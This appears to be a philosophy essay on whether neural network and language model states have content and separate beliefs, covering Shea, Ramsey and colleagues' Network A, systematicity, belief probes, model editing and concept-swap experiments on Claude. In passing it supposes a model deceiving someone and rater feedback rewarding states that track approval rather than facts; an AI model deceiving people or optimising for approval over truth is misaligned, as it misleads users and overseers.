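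The new photographs show that grass causes the unit to fire, but they don't establish that the unit means "grass". The network's answer is correct only when there is a dog, which favours "dog", but the unit acquired its weights by responding to grass, which favours "grass". The same problem arises for the frog, which flicks its tongue at any small dark moving thing, although only flies are worth catching. Function theorists disagree about how to choose between such readings. The possibility of error doesn't settle the matter, because the unit could fire in error on either reading. For example, a blurred photograph of green carpet might set it off, which would be an error even if the unit means "grass".

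### Structural resemblance

A map is about a town partly because the distances on the paper match the distances on the ground. Paul Churchland similarly proposed that an activation pattern's meaning depends on its position relative to the network's other patterns. The pattern for a dog, for example, might be near the pattern for a wolf and far from the pattern for a teapot. On this view, networks with different weights, or even different numbers of units, can have states with the same content.

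Moisl, in *Intrinsic Lexical Intentionality and the Mathematics of Homomorphism*, uses resemblance to explain how a physical system could have original intentionality. His main example is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a smaller hidden layer. The inputs are the 26 letters of the alphabet, each a 12-by-12 grid of dots encoded as 144 numbers. He grouped the letters by similarity, first using the grids and then using the hidden layer's patterns, and got much the same tree both times. Moisl argues that such patterns are about the letters without any interpreter, because the letters cause them, they preserve the similarities between the letters, and they drive the network's output.

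Moisl uses principal component analysis, which redescribes data along the directions in which it varies most. Reducing each letter from 144 numbers to 50 left the tree unchanged, but reducing it to 3 changed the tree substantially. He estimates that about 25 numbers are needed to keep the distances between letters in proportion.

Moisl also claims that every linear transformation preserves distances in this way, which is too strong. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally far from (0, 0), but if we triple every first coordinate, the first point becomes three times as far away as the second. Principal component analysis avoids this when it keeps all the components, because it then only shifts and rotates the data.

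A network that sorts things may have to destroy the structure of its inputs. In the exactly-one network, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) lie about 1.41 apart, but both produce the hidden pattern (1, 0). This merger makes the network useful. Its hidden layer resembles the answers better than it resembles the inputs, and a resemblance theorist has to explain why its resemblance to the answers determines what the layer is about.

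Resemblance is also too easy to find. The two-unit map in the previous section fitted temperatures and prices equally well. Moisl can reply that only one of them caused the patterns, but then causation determines what the patterns are about. It is also unclear what would count as an error. If a smudged E produces a pattern close to F's, the pattern accurately records the dots on the grid. It is wrong only if it was supposed to stand for the letter, and resemblance alone can't establish that it was. Moisl admits that his model is too simple for general use and doesn't cover words such as "truth", which have no visible object to resemble.

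### Role in inference

On another approach, a state's content comes from what leads to it and what follows from it. Someone who has the concept of a dog will infer from "that is a dog" that it is an animal and probably that it barks. Language models do well by this standard, because their states support an enormous number of such transitions. Even the exactly-one network has a simple transition of this kind, because whenever h2 fires, h1 fires too, just as "both are on" implies "at least one is on".

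But "this is a poodle" implies "this is a dog" in the same way, so we can't tell from the pattern of inferences what the states are about. A richer pattern would rule out more interpretations, though perhaps never all of them. The imagined community whose texts share the statistics of English but not its meanings raises this difficulty for a whole language.

Error is a problem here as well. Suppose the dog unit's firing usually makes the network answer "barks", even when the animal is a wolf. This could be a bad inference about wolves, or the unit could mean "something that barks". To call it a bad inference, we need a standard for which transitions belong to the content and which are mistakes. If every transition belongs to the content, no inference can be wrong, and any change to the weights changes what every state means. Defenders can count only some transitions as essential, but then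 they have to say what makes them essential, and training history is one candidate.

### Clusters as carriers of content

All four theories require a choice of which states to assign content to. Shea chooses clusters in activation space. He thinks it is a mistake to choose single units, because a hidden unit often responds to an odd mixture of things, and two networks that have learned the same task seldom divide it among their units in the same way.

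Shea's account mainly covers feedforward networks trained on labelled examples to classify inputs. In these networks, signals pass from input to output without looping back. After training, the experimenter presents the examples again and plots the pattern of hidden-unit activity for each one the network classifies correctly. The points often form clusters. In a network with two hidden units, for example, dogs might cluster around (0.85, 0.85) and cats around (0.15, 0.15). If a new animal produces the pattern (0.70, 0.80), it is about 0.16 from the centre of the dog cluster and 0.85 from the centre of the cat cluster, so later layers will probably treat it as a dog. Shea compares this with a digital computer, where any voltage between 0 and 1.4 might count as a 0.

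Clusters have content, on Shea's account, when they help to explain how the network succeeds with examples that it has not seen before. He sets four conditions:

- The network classifies at least some new samples correctly.
- Those samples fall into clusters that the training samples formed.
- They do so because they share some property with the training samples in the cluster.
- That property is relevant to the classification.

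A cluster then represents the sample as having the relevant property that its members share and members of other clusters lack. In NETtalk, which turns spelling into speech sounds, the clusters represent "vowel" and "consonant". A network that Geoffrey Hinton trained to answer questions about family relationships turned out to be sensitive to people's ages and nationalities, although neither was in its inputs.

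If the animal network's 95 correctly identified dogs form a cluster, Shea's rule gives that cluster the content "dog". The 20 wolves that the network misclassifies as dogs don't count in drawing the cluster, because the rule uses only correctly classified samples. The other 30 wolves lie elsewhere, so belonging to the dog family is not distinctive of the cluster. Shea also excludes arbitrary combinations such as "red or blue or green or yellow", arguing that they play no part in laws of nature. If a new wolf lands in the cluster, that is an error in the hidden layer, even if a later layer corrects it by luck and the network gives the right answer.

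The exactly-one network doesn't qualify. Its hidden layer has a cluster for "exactly one", but there are only four possible inputs. If all four were in the training set, there are no new samples on which the cluster could explain the network's success. The tank network fails because it did badly on the new photographs. Yet we explain its poor performance by the light it was responding to, which suggests that Shea's conditions may exclude some states that we would want to describe as tracking something.

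Shea says explicitly that his proposal does not give networks original intentionality. The hidden clusters get their content from the outputs, and the outputs get theirs from the person who decides what counts as a correct answer. He suggests that in a natural system, purposes derived from evolution could take that person's place.

In *Pre-Determinant Cognition in Neural Networks* (*Communication & Cognition*, 2009), Verhaegh discussed the long argument over whether networks can represent as much as symbolic programs can. He warned against confusing representation with intentionality, because explaining how a network encodes something does not yet explain how its states are about anything. He was willing to accept clusters as one carrier of content among others. But he held that a network trained on "inclusive or" makes a judgement about true and false propositions only when somebody uses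 it that way, and that without such a user its outputs may not be about anything.

Verhaegh's warning applies to engineers who call any useful pattern a representation. It is less damaging to Shea, who holds that clusters can misrepresent, but it does show that his account is incomplete, because his theory of hidden layers takes for granted a standard of correctness that comes from outside the network.

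### The vector grounding problem

Language models make this gap harder to fill, since in the main phase of their training the correct answer is just the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how the lists of numbers inside such a model could be about dogs or rainstorms when it has learned only from text. They adapt Harnad's symbol grounding problem, and begin by separating five things that people call grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, defines them roughly as follows:

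- **Referential** grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world that it stands for.
- **Sensorimotor** grounding connects it to representations used in perception or movement.
- **Relational** grounding connects it to other linguistic representations, through inference or through the company that words keep.
- **Communicative** grounding comes from speakers adjusting to one another until they share an understanding.
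- **Epistemic** grounding connects it to a body of knowledge, such as a database or a culture's texts.

Only referential grounding involves a direct connection to the world. Cojocariu agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that this is the kind of grounding that matters here, but he argues that the problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) puts more weight on the connection between referential and relational grounding.

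In the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that an inner state is about something in the world when it has the right causal and informational relation to that thing, and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. The relation can be indirect. People learn about quarks and ancient cities from books, and a model learns about dogs from text written by people who have encountered them.

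In a 2026 post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning to show that a model can have the right history. Fine-tuning is further training that makes a model more helpful and accurate. If a state persists through this training because it helps the model give true answers, its success depends on how the world is, not only on which words tend to follow which. Their 2023 version particularly emphasized training on human feedback.

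Grindrod finds it odd that such a small part of training should determine whether a model's states have content, since most of the model's abilities are present before fine-tuning. Schüle's view that fine-tuning mainly controls the output supports this doubt. But the doubt isn't decisive, because a trait can acquire a new function when selection begins to preserve it for a new reason, even if the trait hardly changes. We therefore need to know whether fine-tuning preserved a given state because it carried information about the world.

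A more serious problem is that human raters can reward only what seems true to them. Where they are mistaken, a state that tracks what they will approve is rewarded more than one that tracks the facts. Approval is then like the grass in the dog photographs. The problem is smaller when the reward doesn't depend on opinion, such as when it comes from running a program to see whether it works.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that cameras and robot bodies don't automatically make a network's inner states about the world. A model that takes in images may represent nothing beyond patterns of pixels, and attaching a language model to a robot through a separate controller doesn't change what the model's states were selected for. They see more promise in recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, and the robot's body position and movements. Some states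 in such a system may persist because they help it choose successful actions.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what the positive answer achieves if it isn't evidence that models understand language. Coelho Mollo and Millière aim to show only that a model's states can have original intentionality, meaning that they can be about the world without an interpreter. They don't claim this is evidence that the model understands language, and they leave open whether it understands anything.

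### Functions of words

Grindrod prefers to apply Millikan's theory to words. On Millikan's account, a word survives because using it benefits both speakers and hearers. An indicative sentence, for example, typically has the function of giving the hearer a true belief. It does this by corresponding to a state of affairs, much as a bee's dance corresponds to the position of nectar. A particular use of a word inherits its function from earlier uses, whatever is in the speaker's mind at the time.

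The lines an ant leaves in the sand don't derive from earlier meaningful use, but Grindrod argues that a language model's words do, because the model learned from a record of people using words for particular purposes and became sensitive to the factors that led them to use each one. He contrasts this with a program that picks each word based only on the previous one. That program also copies human usage, but it captures so little of why people chose their words that the words' functions hardly explain its output. The difference is one of degree, and Grindrod doesn't say exactly where copying becomes meaningful use.

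*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that human-like performance doesn't necessarily mean a human-like mind, and Grindrod can accept that. He doubts that a model trained only to predict tokens has the world-directed functions that mental content requires. He suggests that a model trained on an invented language whose words referred to nothing might predict the next word just as well. He therefore makes his argument about a model's sentences, not its hidden states.

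### Whether the network uses what a state tracks

A state can carry information that the network never uses. To test for this, an experimenter can check whether the state varies with some condition, then change the state and see what happens to the output. If silencing the dog unit makes no difference to how the network classifies dogs, the unit's 95 firings were a by-product. If the network stops recognising dogs but still recognises cats and cars, the unit was contributing specifically to recognising dogs.

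Coelho Mollo and Millière point to research of this kind on models that learned to predict moves in board games, which indicates that these models can encode the position on the board in a way that causally affects their predictions. The training text doesn't have to describe the position, since a list of moves determines it. Suppose one player in noughts and crosses has taken the centre, and an experimenter changes the relevant state to the value it has when the centre is free. If the model now predicts a move to the centre, it was using that state as a record of the square. The altered state is also wrong about the game, so on this reading it passes the test of error.

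Even this doesn't determine what the state is about. In another game, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If we write the numbers in three rows, 2 7 6, 9 5 1 and 4 3 8, the winning sets are exactly the lines of noughts and crosses. If the same nine letters stood for squares in one game and numbers in the other, the records of the two games could be identical. A state that tracks whether the centre is free would also track whether anyone has claimed the 5, and no intervention on the network could separate the two. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, what the state is about would have to depend on which game produced the records.

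For this reason, Coelho Mollo and Millière make only a tentative claim about models that have learned by prediction alone, which they think is most plausible in domains with strict rules, such as games. In ordinary text, many different states could help a model predict the next word. They suggest that some of these states may track features of the world that people don't pick out, because the pressures that shaped them were so different from those that shaped us. If so, both "dog" and "dog or wolf" may be poor translations of what the hidden unit means.

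## Whether a network has separate beliefs

Believing that dogs have fur requires more than being in a state that is about dogs. The believer takes something to be true, and could lose that belief while keeping nearly all the others. If everything a network knows is spread over all its weights, it is not obvious how it could have one particular belief rather than another. This problem connects the claim that networks have genuine intentionality with the claim that their behaviour is irreducible, because a separate belief would be a part of the network with its own content.

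### What common sense assumes

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that people ordinarily treat beliefs as meaningful, discrete and separately causal, a combination they called propositional modularity. Beliefs count as meaningful because we use them to predict what people will do. They count as discrete because people can gain or lose them one at a time. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

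Common sense treats a person's beliefs as separate causes. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and either belief would let him conclude that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about which belief he used, or whether he used both. He may have held the belief about the hotel for years without using it in this inference.

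Ramsey and colleagues argued that if a certain kind of network is the right theory of human memory, then nothing in the head is a belief as common sense understands it. The network must spread information widely over its weights, and its hidden units must have no natural interpretation individually. It must also be a theory of the psychology itself, not just of the hardware that runs it. They took no position on whether such a theory is right.

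### Sixteen propositions and a seventeenth

To illustrate the argument, Ramsey and colleagues built Network A, which has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, giving 68 weights and five biases. The first eight inputs encode an animal and the other eight encode what it has, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. They trained the network by backpropagation on ten true propositions and six false ones, until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was in the training set.

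No weight in the network is used only for "Dogs have fur". An input of 0 contributes nothing, whatever its weight, so the network's answer depends on the connections from the eight inputs that are on. Each of those eight is also on for at least one other proposition. Six are on for "Dogs have paws", and two are on for "Fish have scales". All the propositions also share the four hidden units and the output.

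Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B the same way, on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and the researchers could not match the differences to the added proposition. In a semantic network, an older kind of model, each proposition has its own labelled node, and deleting the node removes only that proposition. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask which part of Network B is the belief about fish eggs, or whether that belief played a role in a particular answer.

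### Spread out but separable

A network can lose one item and keep another even when both are stored across the same weights, so the conclusion does not follow just from the information being spread out. For example, a memory with two inputs, one output and no hidden units might have to give 3 for the input (1, 1) and 1 for the input (1, −1). Weights of 2 and 1 do this, since 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1, and both weights contribute to both answers. If we change the weights to 1.5 and 1.5, the first input still gives 3, but the second now gives 0, so we have erased the second item and left the first intact. This works because the two input patterns are perpendicular, meaning that multiplying them position by position and adding the products gives 0. The patterns in Network A overlap, and its hidden units apply a curved function, so erasing one item there would be messier.

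Ramsey and colleagues considered a similar objection. A word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, yet someone who knew the system could erase only that sentence. They conceded that finding such a hidden scheme in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to critics to show that one was likely.

Their seventeenth proposition is easier to separate than they suggest. The code for "have eggs" is 11001000, and none of the other sixteen propositions activates the first two of those inputs. The eight weights leading from them therefore have no effect on anything Network A learned. Someone could set those weights so that "Fish have eggs" produced the same hidden pattern as "Fish have scales". Network A would then classify the new proposition as true, and its other sixteen answers would stay the same. The eight weights would also affect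 the answer to "Dogs have eggs", so they would not hold only this belief. Training Network B changed other weights too. Still, a network of this design can store a proposition almost separately, so finding out whether a trained network does so requires examining it.

### Looking somewhere other than the weights

Some critics suggested looking for beliefs in activation patterns. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units reach about 21, 75, 73 and 12 per cent of their maximum, and this pattern is a distinct point in a four-dimensional space. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs persist while people think about other things, whereas the pattern exists only while the network is processing that input. Most readers, for example, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials.

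A disposition to produce the pattern would last, as sugar stays soluble when dry. But the same weights underlie all of a network's dispositions, and Ramsey and colleagues could see no sense in which one disposition might cause an answer while another played no part. That is a good objection to calling these dispositions beliefs, although Network A is a poor test of it. The network evaluates one proposition at a time and never draws a conclusion from several, so it could not make an inference like Clouseau's however it stored its information.

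Other philosophers would drop the demand for separate causes. Radu Bogdan denies that common sense is committed to any particular design of the mind, because he thinks it is a practice of sharing information about people rather than an early scientific theory. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Frances Egan points out that quantum physics does not vindicate our ordinary idea of a table, yet there are tables. William Lycan was willing to give up much of what we commonly say about belief and still call what remained "belief". Ramsey and colleagues replied that by this standard phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, would exist too, because we could say it was really oxygen and the chemists had been badly wrong about it.

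A looser notion of belief may work well for predicting what a system will do. But with it we could not distinguish whether Clouseau's belief about the hotel or his belief about the train led him to conclude that the butler lied. We want to make the same distinction when a language model recommends one job applicant over another and gives its reasons.

### Thoughts with reusable parts

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a different demand, that a model of thought explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this systematicity and explained it by proposing that the two thoughts are built from the same parts in different arrangements. A network could have one unit for the first thought and no way of having the second, so being a network does not explain systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks either lack reusable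 parts and are bad models of thought, or have such parts and merely implement a symbolic system.

Network A partly meets the demand. The code for dogs is the same in every proposition about dogs, but if it appeared in the second half of the input, it would pass through different weights, and nothing the network had learned about dogs would carry over. A network for "loves" built the same way would have to learn about John as lover and John as beloved separately.

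Paul Smolensky's answer was the tensor product, a method for binding any item to any role. Suppose John is (3, 1), Mary is (1, 2), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of beloved is (1, −1). We bind a person to a role by multiplying each of the person's numbers by each of the role's, which gives values for four units. We represent the whole thought by adding the two bindings.

| Pattern | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
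|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mary as beloved | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| **John loves Mary** | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Mary as lover | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| John as beloved | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| **Mary loves John** | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

To find the lover, we add units 1 and 2, add units 3 and 4, and halve the results. For "John loves Mary" this gives (3, 1), which is John. For "Mary loves John" it gives (1, 2), which is Mary. Subtracting instead of adding gives the beloved. We can fully recover the parts, although no unit stands for John or for the role of lover.

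Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts are not really there. A written sentence contains the word "John", whereas the numbers in John's code, 3 and 1, don't appear side by side in the pattern 4, 2, 3, −1. But a unit in the next layer with weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 would receive 3, the first number in John's code, so the rest of the network can respond to who the lover is by ordinary weighted sums. That seems enough for the part to have effects. The objection is stronger as a point about explanation, because Smolensky showed only that a network could use this scheme, and nothing forces it to.

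Researchers disputed for decades whether trained networks develop reusable parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey Elman trained a network in 1991 to predict the next word in sentences built from a vocabulary of 23 words. The network matched singular nouns with singular verbs across intervening clauses, even in new sentences. Gary Marcus objected that it could not extend this to new words, and Steven Phillips replied that symbolic systems were no better in this respect.

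If a network implemented a symbolic system, that would support the claim that it has structured thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn meant "implementation" as a dismissal, since they thought psychologists could then ignore the network. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) argues that the network's details may still reveal which structures it uses. Someone who didn't know the rules of chess could similarly infer from the pawns' matching shapes that they all move alike, even though chess can be played with pieces of other shapes.

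### Criteria for belief in a language model

Researchers can read and alter every number in a language model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model for something that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. They set four criteria, which a model can meet to different degrees.

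Accuracy requires the marks to be mostly right on plain, settled matters that the model should know about. This is too weak on its own, because marks that track some other property correlated with truth could also meet it. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to read truth from a model's activations, but their data included no negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, which showed that the classifiers had not learned to detect truth.

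Coherence requires the sentences a model marks as true or false to be consistent with each other. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence should not change its mark. Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody needs to count the stars in the Milky Way to know that a model should mark only one of "the number of stars is even" and "the number of stars is odd" as true. Burns and colleagues used coherence to search for a model's beliefs, but coherence is not enough to identify them, because marks that tracked what most Westerners believe would be consistent in much the same way as marks that tracked what is true.

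Uniformity requires one method of reading the marks to work across subjects, from cities to numbers. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in activation space separating true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity. They add that the requirement is partly for our convenience, since a model might track truth in a piecemeal way that nobody has yet learned to read.

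The use criterion requires the model to rely on the marks when it produces text. This is the hardest criterion to check because the same belief can lead to different outputs. For example, a model trying to deceive someone needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does.

These criteria don't require separate beliefs. Network A's output unit already marks propositions as true or false accurately. It fails on coherence because it can't take in "not" or "and". A larger network could meet all four criteria and still compute each mark afresh from the same weights. It would distinguish truth from falsehood and act on the difference, which is much of what we want from belief. But Ramsey and colleagues' question about which stored belief caused a given output would still be open.

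David Chalmers sets a more ambitious goal in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He imagines a "thought logging" system that, given the facts about an AI system's algorithm and perhaps its environment, lists as many as possible of its propositional attitudes over time. A propositional attitude is a state such as believing or wanting that something is so. The environment matters if content depends on a state's connections to the world, as most of the theories of content in the previous section hold. Chalmers also considers logging the system's reasons for its attitudes and the mechanisms behind them. A list of beliefs alone would not satisfy Ramsey and colleagues, but a reliable log of reasons would, because it would record that Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel and not the one about the train. Chalmers presents thought logging as a research programme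 and says that we have only piecemeal versions of it even for people.

### Reading a belief and changing it

Researchers train classifiers, called probes, on a model's activations. As with the dog unit, a probe may detect a by-product that the model never uses. Suppose a model's output depends on an inner number a, and another number, b, happens to equal a in every sentence used to train the probe. A probe that uses only b will score 100 per cent, but changing b will not affect the output.

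Changing a state is a stronger test, provided it has the right effects. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. We then push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it is behaving as we would expect if it had lost that belief but kept its beliefs about newspapers. If it produces gibberish, we have only damaged it. If it recommends the newspaper whatever we ask, we may have inserted an answer instead of altering a belief.

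Changes to activations last for a single run, so researchers have to edit a model's weights to change what it has stored. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues edited one middle layer of a language model so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Their method treats the layer as a much larger version of the two-weight memory above, and adds an adjustment designed to affect one item and little else.

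Someone who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also believe it was in Italy. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested for such consequences in 2023 and found that the editing methods often failed to produce them. In 2025 *The Mirage of Model Editing* reported that models produced even the edited fact much less reliably in realistic question answering than earlier tests had indicated. Those tests had overstated reliability partly because they gave the model pieces of the right answer while it was generating its own.

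Missing consequences do not prove that there was no belief. As Ramsey and colleagues observe, a person can believe that the keys are in the refrigerator and still search the bedroom. But when the consequences regularly fail to appear, the edit more likely changed how the model answers certain questions than what it believes. Even a successful edit does not show that the network had been storing its facts in the edited location, since the eight idle weights in Network A would accept a new proposition although they had stored nothing before.

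### Swapping concepts in Claude

The most detailed recent evidence concerns temporary states. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied Claude models made by Anthropic, which also published the work. They looked for states that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it is about to do so.

Gurnee and colleagues first measured how a small change in the activations at a given layer would alter the last layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a grid of numbers, J, for each layer. If h is the list of activations at some position, multiplying h by J and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that h would dispose the model to say, on average across many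 contexts. They call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It also gives each token a direction in activation space, so an experimenter can swap two concepts. If an activation had 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap would give it 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and change nothing else.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, swapping the concept produced the matching answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

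The model seems to have used the concept in the middle step before it computed the answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the direction for "ant" simply contains a little of the answer "6" by swapping the answers directly. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers than swapping the answers did.

These experiments also show that a probe can mislead, since most of what the probes picked up had little to do with how the model reached its answer. For 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for the middle step by averaging activations, then split it into a part that the J-lens directions could explain and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent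 when they prevented it from acting through the J-lens directions.

After Gurnee and colleagues made a single swap, replacing "France" with "China", the model answered three questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. They tried 192 such swaps, using countries, months, animals and number words with four kinds of question for each. The right new answer came first in 76 cases, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps failed most often where the original concept had been only weakly present, and number words did worst. Several different operations use the same state, which is decent evidence of a reusable part in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, at least for some concepts.

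After the swap, the model answered as if the question had been about China, using facts about China that the swap had left unchanged. It did not come to believe that Beijing is the capital of France, so the result is not evidence that a belief changed. The consequences follow more readily here than after an edit to the weights, probably because a weight edit has to change the stored fact itself.

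An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues also bears directly on the Clouseau example. They gave the model passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal state. When they asked which language the passage was in, the answer was French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, the answer was Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked for a continuation of the passage, the output was still fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so the same state was present in all of them but affected only some. Results were similar across eight passages. Ramsey and colleagues had argued that a network with widely distributed information could not have states that are active in one episode and idle in another. This network has such a state, though it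 is a concept held during a single run and not a lasting belief.

The model's lasting knowledge seems to lie mostly outside the J-lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues found that typically about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time, and that they account for less than a tenth of the variance in the activations. Anthropic says that recalling simple facts does not involve them. With the strongest directions removed, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions. But its accuracy on problems with an unspoken middle step fell to near zero in the most severe version of the experiment. So the experiments reveal much more about what a model is currently working with than about how its weights store facts such as the number of legs a spider has.

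Outside checks are still limited. Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists whose theory inspired the study, discuss it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), but they wrote after several rounds of exchanges with one of the researchers, while the study's report was still changing, partly in response to their queries. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes reproducing a small example on an open model. This shows that the method can work outside Anthropic but does not test the success rates.

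Gurnee and colleagues say that some readings make no sense to them, and that the lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two words. They also warn that the lens treats the model's thoughts as a collection of concepts and does not show how they fit together. This matters for belief, since "France" alone is neither true nor false. If the lens showed "John", "loves" and "Mary", we could not tell who loved whom. The model may well represent the difference, as Smolensky's four units do, but the current lens would not show it.

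## Whether the behaviour follows from the parts

When researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside a language model, its answer about legs changed, so the answer depended on values inside the model. This is compatible with the strongest claim of irreducibility, which is that a person who knew everything about a network's parts still could not derive what the whole network does, even with unlimited time and perfect arithmetic.

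### The classic definition

The claim comes from an old dispute about life. Mechanists thought physics and chemistry would explain it, while vitalists thought living things contained an extra ingredient. The philosopher C. D. Broad (1925) described a third possibility, which he called emergence, in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*. Suppose parts A, B and C, in a certain arrangement, always produce a whole with some characteristic property. The property is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how A, B and C behave alone or in other wholes.

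A clock's behaviour is not emergent in this sense. Someone who had never seen a clock could work out what it would do from its construction and from general facts about springs and wheels. Broad contrasted this with silver chloride. He accepted that silver and chlorine completely determine its properties, since combining them in the right way always gives the same result. But as far as chemists knew in 1925, they could discover those properties only by studying samples, because they could not deduce them from what they knew about silver, chlorine or the other compounds of either.

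The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* recounts that claims of emergence in chemistry went out of fashion soon after quantum mechanics began to explain chemical bonds in the late 1920s. So if nobody can derive a property of a network today, that is weak evidence that nobody ever could.

Broad also pointed out that every deduction of this kind needs both a description of how the parts behave separately and an independent law for combining what they do. Suppose one tap delivers 10 litres a minute into a tank and another delivers 5. With both open, the tank may gain less than 15 litres a minute because the taps share a pipe and each delivers less than it did alone. Or one tap may run hot and the other cold, so that the volume changes when the water mixes, although each tap delivers as much as before. We usually overlook the need for a combining law because we have learned the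 common ones from other cases.

### Two ways a derivation can fail

Stephan and four colleagues, most of them cell biologists, later examined Broad's definition more closely in *Emergence and Its Place in Nature* (Boogerd, Bruggeman and colleagues, 2005). They found that it covers two different ways a derivation can fail. To derive a property of a whole from facts about its parts outside that whole, we first have to work out how the parts will behave inside it, and then what the whole will do as a result. A property meets the horizontal condition if we can't take the first step, and the vertical condition if we can't take the second. Either failure makes the property irreducible, because the derivation needs both steps.

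The conditions are independent because one step can fail while the other succeeds. Broad thought that when we say a substance smells of ammonia, we don't mean that its parts move in a certain way. If so, even a full description of how the parts move would leave out the smell, and the vertical condition would hold. The molecules could still move as we would expect from studying them in simpler mixtures. The reverse could happen in an organism. Its molecules might behave in ways that nobody could predict from test-tube chemistry, but anyone who knew how they behaved could see why the organism reproduces.

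### The conditions applied to the exactly-one network

To check the vertical condition, we take the behaviour of the three units inside the network as given. The network's behaviour in all four cases follows immediately, because what the network does is what its output unit does.

To check the horizontal condition, we test each unit outside the network. The hidden unit h1 fires when its total input is 1 or 2, and the hidden unit h2 fires only when its total input is 2. The output unit has two inputs, and of their four possible combinations, it fires only when the input from h1 is on and the input from h2 is off. The combination of h2 on and h1 off never occurs in the assembled network, so testing the output unit separately covers more of its behaviour than observing it in the network would. Each unit behaves the same way in the network as it does outside it, and the combining law is that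 one unit's output becomes the next unit's input, so the network meets neither condition.

If three physical units shared a weak battery, one unit's voltage could drop whenever another fired. This effect would come from the battery and the wiring, which an engineer could also study separately. The equations that define the network include no such side effects, and computers are designed to prevent them.

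### What carries over to a language model

A tester can work out how a unit responds to every possible input without trying every combination, which would take far too long for a unit with many inputs. The three-input sigmoid unit from the first section has weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. Each output of a sigmoid corresponds to exactly one total, so the tester can calculate the total from the output. With all inputs off, the total is 0.5. With only the first input on it is 0.7, with only the second 0.8, and with only the third 1.4. These four measurements give the tester the bias and all three weights, which determine the unit's response to every possible input. A unit with a thousand inputs would need 1,001 measurements. Some functions in current models give the same output for different totals, so the same method takes more care with those units.

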